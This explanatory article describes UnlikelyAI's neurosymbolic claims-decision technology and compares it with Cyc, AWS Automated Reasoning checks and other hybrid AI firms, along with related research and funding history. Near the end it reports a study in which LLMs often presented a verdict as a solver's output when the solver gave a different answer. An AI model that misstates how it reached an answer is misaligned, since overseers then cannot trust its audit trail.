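# Unlikely AI: its place among hybrid AI companies and how its prospects have been judged

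## The company and how its system reaches a decision

UnlikelyAI, also written Unlikely AI, is a London company whose software makes decisions that depend on written rules, such as whether an insurance policy covers a claim. It offers customers AI whose decisions a person can check. It targets banking, insurance and accounting, and its customers include Lloyds Banking Group and SBS Insurance, according to The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week*.

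William Tunstall-Pedoe, the founder and chief executive, previously built True Knowledge, a voice assistant company later renamed Evi. Amazon bought it in 2012, though the investor Amadeus Capital's profile *Unlikely AI* gives 2013. Tunstall-Pedoe then joined the team that designed and launched Alexa, which used much of Evi's technology. He left Amazon in 2016, according to his biography at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. Built In's company listing *UnlikelyAI* dates the new firm to 2018, and other accounts give 2019, both before ChatGPT's release.

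In *The Trust Ceiling* (2026), published on Substack under the name williamtp, Tunstall-Pedoe begins his case for the firm by contrasting two kinds of software. Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. It either does what its specification requires or has a bug, and a bug stays fixed once someone fixes it, because the same inputs always give the same result. Symbolic AI is software of this kind, and reasons by applying explicit rules to explicitly stated facts stored in a knowledge base. UnlikelyAI's head of engineering, in TechRadar's *I'm an AI engineer but I don't trust artificial intelligence yet*, compares it to a spreadsheet, whose sums nobody checks twice. Symbolic AI is weak at handling ordinary language, just as a spreadsheet can do nothing with a letter from a policyholder.

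Neural networks learn from examples instead of following rules that people write. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are useful. A large language model (LLM), such as GPT or Claude, is a neural network that has learned from large text collections to generate text "by predicting what comes next", as *Large Language Models* (2026) puts it. Tunstall-Pedoe objects that everything such a model produces is a best guess. Some of its answers will be wrong, and some of those will be hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. The same question can also get a different answer on the next try, and nobody can reliably explain why the model gave a particular answer.

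*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) independently supports his last point. It argues that the reasoning an LLM writes out before its answer can mislead, and is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding the model. The contrast makes conventional software look somewhat better than it is, since its bugs can go unnoticed for years. Still, a person who finds a wrong rule in conventional software can change it, while a neural network has no such rule to edit.

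Neurosymbolic AI, or hybrid AI, is any system that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Deirdre Meehan, a staff engineer at Unlikely AI, includes AlphaGo in the category (Meehan, in *Neurosymbolic AI*, a conference talk). DeepMind's Go program used neural networks to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and a search algorithm to explore what might follow. A chatbot with a calculator would arguably qualify too. Because the category is so wide, a buyer learns little from the label, and it matters more which part of the system controls the decision.

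In most current products, a language model picks the tool, writes the database query and interprets the result. Tunstall-Pedoe argues in his second essay, *Breaking Through AI's Trust Ceiling*, that a tool such as a calculator is exact but the model guesses at every step around it, so the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. In a hypothetical process with twenty independent steps that each succeed 99% of the time, all twenty would succeed only about 82% of the time. He grants that checks and retries improve reliability, but they add work to every question. UnlikelyAI instead uses neural networks at the start and end of the process and explicit rules for the reasoning in between.

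### Translating first, answering later

Meehan describes two phases. In the understanding phase, the system takes in a document such as an insurance policy, along with sample scenarios that show the kinds of question it will have to answer. It translates the document into a symbolic form, roughly a decision tree, which people can review. Turning ordinary text into rules that a program can execute is generally called formalisation. This phase takes place before anyone submits a claim.

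In the answering phase, the system takes a question, again in ordinary language, and evaluates it against the tree. It returns "yes", "no" or "don't know", along with the steps that led to the answer. Those steps, with the rules and facts behind them, form the audit trail. When the answer is "don't know", the system abstains and passes the case to a person.

Tunstall-Pedoe calls the general pattern STRIDE, for Semantic TRanslation Into Deterministic Execution, and the symbolic form of a policy a Policy Tree. He also raises an objection himself, that a neural network still does the translating, so the unreliability may only have moved to that step. He replies that an insurer translates a consumer policy once and may then run tens of thousands of claims against it, so a slow, thorough check of the translation is worthwhile. He also argues that a Policy Tree is easier to check than a computer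 program. Programs can express any computation, which makes them hard to verify in general, whereas a Policy Tree is deliberately limited and its parts correspond to parts of the original text, so a reviewer can compare the two side by side.

These are decent reasons to think that checking is affordable, but they aren't evidence of how often it succeeds. The argument from cost also applies only to some uses, since there is little to gain from translating a contract that someone will consult once.

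A Policy Tree ends in questions of fact, called "leaves", and here too a neural network can be involved, because a language model may have to answer them from what the claimant wrote. Tunstall-Pedoe acknowledges that these answers can be wrong. He argues in defence that each question is narrow, that "unknown" is a permitted answer, and that the answer appears by name in the audit trail. How much interpretation to settle in the tree and how much to leave to the leaves is a design choice, which he compares to a dial.

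Policy Trees are one product of the pattern. Another is what he calls a Context Free Response, a short, self-contained statement that someone has approved in advance. The system picks one and reproduces it word for word. He says it cannot hallucinate because it composes nothing, and that it can fail only by giving an answer that doesn't address the question. That holds only while the approved statement is true. If a company changes its parental leave rules but forgets to update the statement, employees will keep receiving the old one.

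### Universal Language

The firm's more ambitious project, which lies behind these products, is a machine language called UL (Universal Language), meant to express anything a human language can. The fullest public account of it is a patent application, *Computer Implemented Method for the Automated Analysis or Use of Data* (2023).

In UL, every thing or concept has its own identifier, typically a long random number, so a pen for writing and a pen for sheep have different ones. Brackets group identifiers into statements. Written with readable nicknames instead of numbers, `(IsA Brie (Cheese (Creamy French)))` means that Brie is a creamy French cheese. Rules use the same notation. For example, `(ConsequenceOf (OriginatesFrom X France) (HasAttribute X French))` means that anything from France is French.

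To answer a yes/no question, the engine first tries to prove the statement in question. It searches the stored statements, runs any calculation that applies, and works backwards through the rules from the conclusion to the conditions that would establish it. If it finds a proof, it answers Yes. Otherwise it tries to prove the negation, and answers No if it succeeds. If both attempts fail, it answers DontKnow.

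Suppose the store holds the rule above and the fact that Brie comes from France, but nothing about where Cheddar comes from. The engine answers Yes to "Is Brie French?" and DontKnow to "Is Cheddar French?", because nothing in the store rules out Cheddar being French. A lot of database software would answer no to the second question, because it treats missing facts as false. The difference matters for an insurer, since a gap in the paperwork should not count as proof against the claimant. The application also allows a limit on how long a chain of rules the engine will explore, to keep it fast, so DontKnow can also mean that the engine reached that limit.

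It is hard to tell from outside how much of this runs in the product that insurers buy. Tunstall-Pedoe says that UL has a defined syntax and a reasoning engine that the firm has operated at scale, but that the full vision will take "substantial further investment". The firm's retrieval software already uses the global identifiers, and a Policy Tree "can incorporate" them, but that does not mean Policy Trees are written in UL. Earlier projects of this sort, including Cyc, relied on people to enter knowledge by hand, and he is betting that language models can now translate it into UL.

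Amadeus Capital describes UL as central to the company and claims that the approach eliminates hallucinations. The founder makes a weaker claim, that neural error "does not vanish entirely".

*Computer Implemented Methods for the Automated Analysis or Use of Data* (Tunstall-Pedoe, Heywood and colleagues, 2026), a patent application, describes a different arrangement. An LLM passes its output to a separate symbolic system, which reasons over it and sends back a better prompt. In one version, a moderation service can use the recorded reasoning to refuse or rephrase what the LLM wrote. A patent application shows what a firm wants to protect, which may differ from what it runs. UnlikelyAI does not appear to have published the format of a Policy Tree, which language models do the translating, or how often a first translation contains a mistake, which would be the most useful of these to know.

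### A phone policy, worked through

An invented policy for stolen phones, with one condition and one exclusion, shows what the design can and cannot guarantee. The insurer pays if the owner reports the theft to the police within 48 hours of discovering it, unless the owner had left the phone unattended in a public place. The tree has one leaf for the condition and one for the exclusion, and the answer is yes only if the first comes out as yes and the second as no.

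| The claimant's account | Reported within 48 hours of discovery? | Left unattended in public? | Does the policy pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief snatched the phone from her hand, and she went to the police that evening | Yes | No | **Yes** |
| He left the phone on a café table while he was in the toilet, and reported the theft an hour later | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| She found the phone stolen when she got off a bus, and reported it that night | Yes | Unknown | **Don't know** |

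The third claim goes to a claims handler, who might ask whether the claimant's phone had been in her pocket or on the next seat. If she had waited a week to report the theft, the system would have rejected the claim even without that fact, because failing the reporting condition is enough for a rejection. The system abstains over a missing fact only when the decision depends on it.

Suppose the translation went slightly wrong, and the tree counts the 48 hours from the theft instead of from its discovery. A man comes home from a fortnight's holiday, finds that a burglar has taken his phone, and calls the police within the hour. The policy entitles him to payment, but the system rejects the claim. Its audit trail records that he didn't report the theft within 48 hours and therefore gets no payment, and each step follows from the one before. The software's consistency then harms the insurer,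 because it will repeat the mistake on every similar claim.

Such slips are easy to make, even for the people who devised the notation. The 2023 patent application includes an example statement with an English translation beside it. In the translation, Joe Biden was US president on 23 July 2021, but the statement itself refers to George W. Bush. The UL validation rules in the application would not catch this error, because they test whether a statement is well formed, for instance whether it has the right number of parts of the right type. The application notes that a valid statement can be untrue.

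A human reviewer has a fair chance of catching a mistranslated rule, and correcting it once fixes the rule for every later decision. Checking two clauses is easy, but a real policy may have dozens, with definitions on one page that change the meaning of words on another. The reviewer has to know both insurance and the notation well enough to notice that "theft" has replaced "discovery". Testing sample claims would reveal that error only if one of them included a delay between the theft and its discovery. Tunstall-Pedoe similarly complains that tests of computer code sample its behaviour and prove nothing. The problem is less severe for test claims because a tree is much simpler than a program.

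The other error occurs when the language model at the leaf misinterprets the claimant's own words. A woman writes that she left her phone on the table with her sister while she went to order, and a thief took it. The model records the phone as unattended because she wrote that she "left her phone on the table". The system still rejects the claim, even though its rules are correct. Reviewing the rules won't reveal the error, because it lies in the facts recorded for one case, and the next claimant will phrase things differently.

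Exact rule-following cannot remove either error, because it ensures only that the conclusion follows from the system's rules and facts, which may themselves be wrong. A spreadsheet will likewise correctly add a column that contains a mistyped figure. The abstention may also fail, because it depends on the language model returning "unknown" when it should. In his first essay Tunstall-Pedoe dismisses the "I don't know" of an ordinary LLM as "a statistical guess about whether the system is guessing". The same is true of a leaf that an LLM fills in. His design limits the guess to one question of fact instead of a whole claim, which probably helps.

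The audit trail also helps, provided somebody checks it against the original claim. The woman with the sister can see the exact reason for the refusal and dispute it. A mistaken payment is less likely to be noticed, because the customer has no reason to complain and insurers automate claims largely so that their staff need not reread them.

A clear explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), a user study, found that people who saw a model's reasoning, or an explanation produced afterwards, were more inclined to accept its answer whether or not it was correct. Explanations from LLMs may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and the participants had no means of checking. A claims handler who has the policy and the claimant's letter can check the answer against them, but one who reads only the trail is not much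 better off than the participants were.

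## From Cyc to today's hybrid AI companies

In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began writing down common sense as logical rules that a computer could reason with. His project, Cyc, concentrated on knowledge too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. The rule-based programs of the time lacked this knowledge. A medical program given a description of a rusty car with reddish spots might diagnose measles, because it had no rule that cars don't fall ill.

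Lenat's staff, who included many philosophers, wrote the rules in a logical language called CycL. Cyc could answer a question by working back through the rules to known facts, as UnlikelyAI's engine for Universal Language does. CycL could also express things that simpler notations can't. A rule could hold by default, so Cyc would treat a bird as able to fly until somebody added that it was a penguin. Each statement belonged to a context, so "Socrates is alive" could be true in 470 BC and false in 1995. This expressiveness made general reasoning slow. Cycorp, the company Lenat formed around the project, built more than 1,100 specialised reasoning engines, and in 2010 it switched off the most general one because Cyc ran faster without it.

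Cyc's builders found it hard to think of every obvious fact. One early rule stated that bronze remains bronze when it melts, so Cyc concluded that a melted bronze statue was still a statue, because nobody had added that a statue has to keep its shape. By 1995, according to Lenat's article *CYC*, the project had taken a person-century of work and held about a million handmade rules. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts the eventual size at roughly 30 million statements, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work.

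Lenat meant people to write only part of Cyc's knowledge base. He expected Cyc to eventually know enough to read ordinary text and learn for itself, and around 1990 he thought this would happen by 1995. He kept pushing the date back. Liu judges the project a failure because Cyc never reached that point.

Cyc found paying customers. In 2016 Lenat told MIT Technology Review that Cyc was more or less done, and a partner firm was using it to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies (*An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, 2016). Banks and US intelligence agencies also paid for applications, and Cycorp stayed profitable for decades. It is less clear that the common-sense rules were useful, since most of the known applications look like ones an ordinary database or a small specialist rule system could have handled. Lenat claimed in 2019 that 95% of the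 statements Cyc used to answer the clinic's queries had already been in the knowledge base. That is decent evidence that knowledge carries over between projects, but it doesn't show that a system built for the clinic alone would have done worse.

### The dispute over Cyc's lesson

Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, defend the approach in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). Like Tunstall-Pedoe, they want to join LLMs to a system that can show every step of its reasoning. They present Cyc as such a system and say it can reason in real time despite the richness of its logic.

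Outsiders had little chance to test what Cyc could do. In 2015, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that researchers may have ignored Cyc because it was a closed system. Wolfram never managed to use it, but in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)* (2023) he calls it "a magnificent experiment" and thinks it showed that logic alone is not enough. In the obituary carried by Dignity Memorial (2023), Marcus judged that Lenat "never completely succeeded" but had shown part of the way.

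Tunstall-Pedoe's earlier company belongs to the same tradition. *True Knowledge* (Tunstall-Pedoe, 2010) describes a system that answered everyday questions by using inference to combine structured facts. It improved mainly when people added knowledge, not when programmers wrote more code. Semantic Focus' *True Knowledge* reports that users could contribute facts too, so the company didn't have to write every entry itself. By 2010 the system was answering millions of questions a month. Its aim was more modest than Cyc's, and Amazon's purchase of the company suggests that such a knowledge base could be worth having, though an LLM can now answer most questions of this kind without one.

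Sceptics conclude from Cyc that hand-written rules do not scale. In the late 1980s Lenat's team reckoned that a single rule took about 80 minutes to write and test, and there was no obvious end to the exceptions. The usual reply is that LLMs can now draft the rules. Cyc's history partly supports this, because Cycorp never managed to automate the translation from English. In 2006 reviewers judged that only about half of the sentences its software produced were correct, and by 2023 Lenat and Marcus thought ChatGPT was often better than Cyc at understanding language.

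The reply shows that drafting rules now takes little effort, but not whether checking them has also become easier. In 2023 Cycorp's staff still checked every rule by hand, although software had sped up the writing. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had language models repeatedly translate safety requirements for dialysis machines, and found that ambiguous requirements produced rules that were not logically equivalent. Such disagreement is a useful warning of ambiguity, but someone still has to decide which reading is right. Judson and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, add that the reliability of such translations depends critically on how people prompt the model.

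Cyc's failure is weak evidence against UnlikelyAI's Policy Trees but much stronger evidence against its Universal Language (UL). Cyc needed common sense because Lenat wanted it to reason about anything. A Policy Tree needs only the conditions in one policy, and the language model at the leaves supplies the common sense, for example that a phone on a table beside the owner's sister is not unattended. UL, like CycL, is meant to express whatever people can say. LLMs may give UL a chance that CycL never had, but Cyc's customers mostly bought narrow applications, and UnlikelyAI's customers may well do the same.

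### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a system much like UnlikelyAI's. Its Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) uses the example of a mortgage lender that uploads its approval rules. The software turns them into variables, such as the applicant's credit score, and logical rules that connect them. Staff can inspect these rules and test them on sample questions.

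Once the policy is ready, language models translate each of the chatbot's answers into the same notation. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, then compares the answer with the policy. The answer is "valid" if it follows from the policy and "invalid" if it contradicts it. If it could be true or false depending on facts nobody has supplied, the result is "satisfiable", which is close to UnlikelyAI's "don't know".

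*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, AWS's own paper on the product, gives an example in which this works well. A park charges $37.50 in low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can get in, and the chatbot tells her no, because the total is $35.75. But the park also sells 60-cent credits that each count as a dollar towards admission. Using them cuts her discount to 25% but still brings the total down to about $35.34. The solver found this possibility and returned "satisfiable". Two Claude models from 2025 accepted the chatbot's answer as correct.

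AWS's headline figure is harder to interpret. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. In the paper's main test, the product recognised about 15 of every 100 correct answers, where a buyer might reasonably have expected 99.

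An and colleagues ran 1,689 checks on answers to questions about documents. The answer was correct in 1,131 of these checks. The system approved 179 answers, of which 169 were correct.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Checks that did not end in a wrong approval, out of all 1,689 | 99.4% |
| Precision | Correct answers among the 179 approved | 94.4% |
| Recall | Approved answers among the 1,131 correct ones | 14.9% |
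| Accuracy | Right verdicts, approving or not, out of all 1,689 | 42.4% |

Soundness is the only measure above 99%, and a checker that approved nothing would score 100% on it. The paper acknowledges that soundness rewards withholding approval, so it also reports recall. It defends the trade-off by arguing that a wrong approval, such as telling a customer that she qualifies for an interest-free loan when she doesn't, does more harm than sending a correct answer for review. That is sensible for a lender, but roughly one in eighteen approvals was still wrong.

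LLMs judging without formal rules made 30 wrong approvals, while AWS's system made ten. But the LLMs recognised 32% of the correct answers, about twice as many as AWS's system did. So the logic reduced the most harmful errors, but by less than readers might expect from the phrase "mathematical rigor" in AWS's advertising. Newer models would probably improve both methods, since AWS's system also relies on LLMs for its translations.

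Nobody had reviewed the rules in that test, and human review seems to help considerably. The AWS team spent several person-hours correcting a translation of Ryanair's refund policy. On 62 test cases, wrong approvals fell from two to none and recall rose from 25% to 45.5%, although the team had used many of those cases while making the corrections. The policy first refuses refunds to passengers who didn't take a flight that operated, then later makes an exception for those denied boarding by the airline. One problem with the first translation was that it missed this connection and produced two conflicting rules. An insurance policy with its exclusions at the back could easily cause the same problem in Policy Tree. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes more help for customers making such corrections, and acknowledges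 that results depend on how well they define the policy.

### Rules that decide and rules that check

UnlikelyAI's claims system uses rules to make the decision, while AWS uses them to check an answer that an LLM has already given. When an answer fails, the LLM can try again with the solver's feedback, or a person can take over. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of accepted answers from 9% to 46%. AWS's approach suits a chatbot, because customers may ask it anything. A Policy Tree can answer only the questions its makers planned for, but it doesn't need an LLM to propose the right answer first.

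The two designs otherwise share a weak point, because both need an LLM to turn a customer's words into facts. AWS has three models translate each answer and, by default, requires all three to agree, whereas UnlikelyAI relies on keeping the questions narrow. UnlikelyAI does not appear to have published a test comparing the two methods.

Other companies fall on either side of this divide. The startup Augmented Intelligence (AUI) uses symbolic rules to control what happens in a conversation. Its model, Apollo-1, handles tasks such as changing a booking, where a business wants certain steps to follow its policy every time. The neural part deals with the customer's language. UMNAI also wants decisions that people can inspect, but it builds neural networks whose workings can be read as rules, so the rules come from data instead of documents. That could help a bank that has thousands of past loan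 decisions but no written account of how it made them. The rules would also reproduce the bank's past mistakes.

Imandra's approach comes from formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, and the company has applied it to financial trading systems. Silverman writes in *Logos Research plans to make AI reasoning trustworthy in high-stakes environments* that Logos Research, a London spinout from Imperial College, wants to do something similar for code written by AI models, including code for algorithmic trading. Both firms check work that a person or a model has already done, but a proof of this kind does not catch mistakes in the specification itself.

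Kennedys IQ, the technology arm of the law firm Kennedys, is closer to UnlikelyAI's market. It sells insurers a neurosymbolic product called SmartRisk. It presumably has insurance lawyers available to review the rules, whereas UnlikelyAI has to hire such experts or rely on its customers' expertise.

Metis Reasoning, the newest of these companies, has the widest ambitions. Thore Graepel, who helped create AlphaGo, unveiled it in London in October 2026 (Butcher, 2026, *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*). Metis keeps an explicit record of its system's knowledge, the certainty of that knowledge and the evidence for each conclusion. A separate reasoning process forms hypotheses and tests them. Graepel wants to use the system in science, medicine and robotics. This is a harder problem than UnlikelyAI's because no document settles whether a new drug works,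 while an insurer's policy largely settles what the insurer has promised to pay.

Metis has a prototype, and scientists connected with its founders' biotechnology ventures have tried it. At the launch, the company had not yet published independent benchmarks. Graepel expected then to offer a sturdier version for outside testing within three to six months.

| | Where the rules or knowledge come from | What the neural part does | What gets checked | Who uses it |
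|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UnlikelyAI** | A customer's documents, translated in advance | Translates documents and reads each case | The translated rules, which then decide cases | Insurers and banks |
| **AWS** | A customer's documents, translated in advance | Writes the answer, and translates it for checking | Each answer, against the policy | Firms in education, finance and logistics |
| **Metis** | Evidence that the system gathers | Interprets language and images | Hypotheses, against the evidence | Scientists trying a prototype |

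Most of what UnlikelyAI offers is therefore available from Amazon in some form. AWS also drafts rules from a company's documents, lets staff correct them, flags questions the facts don't settle, and records the rules behind a verdict. Its checks also work with other companies' models. UnlikelyAI's claims product differs mainly in being narrower. It repeatedly makes the same yes-or-no decision about a document, and its rules produce the answer rather than checking one.

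That may be enough for a good business, since insurers have many such decisions to make. But AWS already has a solver and a way to translate policies, and could probably build a similar product. Tunstall-Pedoe told The Innovator that the firm's "unique proprietary technology" sets it apart. As with Cyc, outsiders can't easily test that claim while the technology stays private. An insurer could test it by running several of these systems on the same past claims and counting how many each wrongly paid, wrongly refused or passed to a person.

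## How investors, journalists and researchers judged its prospects

UnlikelyAI's early investors backed it mainly because of its founder. In October 2020, 26 angel investors (wealthy individuals investing their own money) put in £1.1m. In September 2022 the firm announced a $20m seed round, typically a startup's first money from venture capital funds. Amadeus Capital and Octopus Ventures co-led the round, according to Amadeus Capital's *Unlikely AI raises $20m in oversubscribed seed round* (2022). Cambridge Innovation Capital and Metaplanet, the investment firm of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also took part, and 19 of the angels invested again.

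Amelia Armour of Amadeus said Tunstall-Pedoe had the knowledge and experience to build a very valuable global company. Simon King of Octopus recalled that his firm had backed Evi early and had seen Tunstall-Pedoe's ability there. Cambridge Innovation Capital (2022) said it was pleased to support him after he had long advised the firm. Christopher North, one of the angel investors, had run Amazon's UK business after Amazon bought Evi. These investors' confidence carries some weight because they knew the founder's work, but their close ties to him also make them less independent judges of his next idea. None of the funds mentioned a test of the technology.

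It is unclear whether the firm has raised much since. The Innovator gives an unexplained total of $25m, but the two announced rounds add up to about $21.4m. Tech.eu's funding database lists nothing after September 2022. By July 2024 the firm had 60 full-time staff, according to *Alexa co-creator gives first glimpse of Unlikely AI’s tech strategy* (Butcher, TechCrunch, 2024). If each cost £100,000 a year, which is only a guess, the seed money would have lasted about three years. So by now the firm presumably has significant revenue, money it hasn't announced, or a smaller payroll.

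### A changing pitch

When Tunstall-Pedoe announced the seed round, he told Bloomberg that everyone was "locked onto a path of machine learning with big neural networks". He thought it "very unclear" that this path would lead to a generally intelligent machine, and called his own approach contrarian (Turner (2022), in *One of the chief brains behind Amazon Alexa*). OpenAI released ChatGPT eleven weeks later. UKTN (2022) noted that the firm's only public demonstration at the time was Ross, an AI that solved cryptic crossword clues in an app called Crossword Genius. Ross could also explain its solutions, but its skill at crosswords was little evidence of how well the technology would work for an insurer.

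The firm disclosed almost nothing else for nearly two years. In July 2024 it told TechCrunch that its approach was neurosymbolic and that it was building a "trustworthy" platform for many kinds of application. Butcher called the founder "coy" about these applications and described the firm as a maker of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as GPT.

Two months later Tunstall-Pedoe told the technology site Sifted that the firm was not training a massive model. He thought LLMs had "largely become commoditised", with little to tell them apart, and was glad to be out of that expensive business. He wanted to build a trillion-dollar technology company in the UK instead of selling to an American buyer. The US had six such companies and Europe had none. Smith (2024), in *William Tunstall-Pedoe sold his startup Evi to Amazon*, reported that the firm still had no product on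 the market and was working with one early partner. It was concentrating on law, finance, healthcare or insurance, but wouldn't say which. Cullen, in *Entrepreneur UK's London 100*, describes it as "starting with healthcare", but the customers it now names are in banking and insurance.

The 2022 doubt and the 2024 plan are compatible but rest on different arguments. In 2022 he thought neural networks might be a dead end on the way to general intelligence, but by 2024 he saw them as a cheap component he could buy from others. The plan doesn't depend on the earlier doubt, which helps the firm because LLMs have advanced a great deal since 2022. The trillion-dollar ambition is harder to connect to software that decides insurance claims. Achieving it would probably take the broad platform he described to TechCrunch, or something like UL.

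All three articles rely heavily on interviews with the founder or his staff, and none reports an independent test of the technology. They are useful evidence of what the firm wanted people to believe at each stage.

### Researchers' arguments for and against hybrids

The best academic support for the approach comes from *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), by Vaishak Belle, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, and Gary Marcus. They dispute the view that "scaling is all you need", meaning that larger neural networks with more data will eventually fix the faults of today's. They object that a neural network assigns probabilities to possible outputs, so it can always produce one that breaks a rule it ought to follow. It also has no simple way to take in expert knowledge that isn't in its training data, and it tends to fail in situations unlike those it trained on. A separate symbolic component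 can hold the rules explicitly and enforce them.

Their main success story is Google DeepMind's work on olympiad mathematics. In AlphaGeometry, a language model suggests steps and a symbolic engine deduces what follows from them. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, adds a Tufts University experiment on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of pieces without putting a larger one on a smaller one. A hybrid solved the three-block version 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the better of two neural models for controlling robots. On a four-block version it had not seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models never did. Marcus grants that the researchers built the hybrid for this purpose, and that hybrids will not solve every problem.

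A puzzle with fixed rules is a fair stand-in for an insurance policy, so this gives some support to UnlikelyAI's design. The broader argument helps the firm less than it might seem to, because Belle and Marcus also count an LLM that writes and runs its own code as a hybrid, although they acknowledge some debate about that. On their definition, OpenAI has been selling hybrids for years, so they could be right about the future of AI and UnlikelyAI could still go out of business.

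Published scepticism is mostly about the approach rather than the firm. The classic statement is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (a method by which software learns through trial and error). Sutton argued that AI researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first but later holds the programs back. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, such programs lost to general methods based on search and learning, which improved as computing power got cheaper. A sceptic would count Cyc as another example of built-in knowledge holding a program back. On this view, UnlikelyAI is working around weaknesses that the next few LLMs won't have.

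The lesson seems to fit Policy Trees badly, however. Programs that taught themselves chess without human strategy still needed somebody to give them the rules. An exclusion in an insurance policy is more like a rule of chess than a strategy, because it defines which answer is correct. Sutton's argument is a bigger problem for UL, whose designers chose by hand how a machine should represent meaning. Still, if an LLM can read the policy and the claim and reliably reach the right answer, an insurer might not pay for a Policy Tree as well.

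### Whether LLMs still guess

Tunstall-Pedoe's case depends partly on LLMs giving confident answers when they lack the information. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health and business, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all its responses that weren't correct, including refusals and partial answers. A model that gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 10 out of 40, or 25%.

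Hallucination rates differ widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, 68%, but its net score was only 46. The net score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Claude must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and less than 5% wrong, because it declined to answer far more often than Claude when it didn't have the correct answer.

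These results weaken the claim that an LLM cannot usefully abstain. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score of any model as well as a low hallucination rate, which a model could achieve alone by refusing everything. Progress has also been fast. The best models scored barely above zero when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark that November, and Carbon now scores 54 on a revised set that leaves out questions that had become too easy. A buyer who picks the wrong LLM today may get far more false answers, which is hard to reconcile with Tunstall-Pedoe's remark in 2024 that there was little to tell LLMs apart.

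The AA-Omniscience results are less informative about insurance claims, because the benchmark tests a model's recall of facts, whereas a claims system is given the policy and the claimant's letter. A model might decline to answer when unsure of an obscure fact and still misread an exclusion. UnlikelyAI can also benefit when models get better at abstaining, because it uses them at the leaves of its Policy Trees.

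### Whether rules beat asking directly

Two studies from 2026 compared a hybrid with an LLM working alone on real contracts and reached rather different results. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen et al., 2026) used 610 examples based on non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), in which companies promise to keep information secret. Each example pairs a passage with a statement, and the task is to decide whether the passage proves the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Always answering "open" would be right 48% of the time.

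The researchers tested each of five LLMs in three ways. In the first, they asked the LLM directly. In the second, the LLM translated the passage and the statement into logic, and a solver called Z3 decided the answer. In the third, the LLM made the same translation but decided the answer itself.

| Model | Asked directly | Translated, solver decides | Translated, LLM decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 74.5% | 83.0% |
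| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 45.3% | 64.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 48.3% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 42.1% | 58.6% |

The solver did better than asking the model directly only when Claude wrote the translations. With DeepSeek and Llama, it did worse than always answering "open". The problem was the translations. Some added obligations that weren't in the contract, and others left out an assumption that the conclusion needed. More than a quarter of Llama's translations still weren't usable code after three rounds of repairs, while all of Claude's eventually were.

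Using the solver with Claude also reduced the errors that would worry an insurer most. Claude wrongly found that the passage proved the statement in 20.3% of all examples when asked directly, and in 3.9% with the solver.

Wang and colleagues found a problem with the third column, which looks like the best of both, at least for Claude. The LLMs often gave a verdict as the solver's when running the solver on the same logic produced a different one. This happened in 15.3% to 52.5% of cases, depending on the model. A firm that sells audit trails can't use such answers, even if many are right, because the logic on record didn't produce them.

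The test is harder on hybrids than UnlikelyAI's own setting would be, because the LLM had to translate a new passage into logic for every question and no expert checked the logic for errors in meaning. The standard of correctness was also strict. In one example, the passage allowed a company to use information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed", and the statement to be judged limited use to the purposes stated in the agreement. The right answer was "open", because the agreement might not state the purpose. Many lawyers would read the contract less literally, and the study's annotators disagreed on 19% of the examples.

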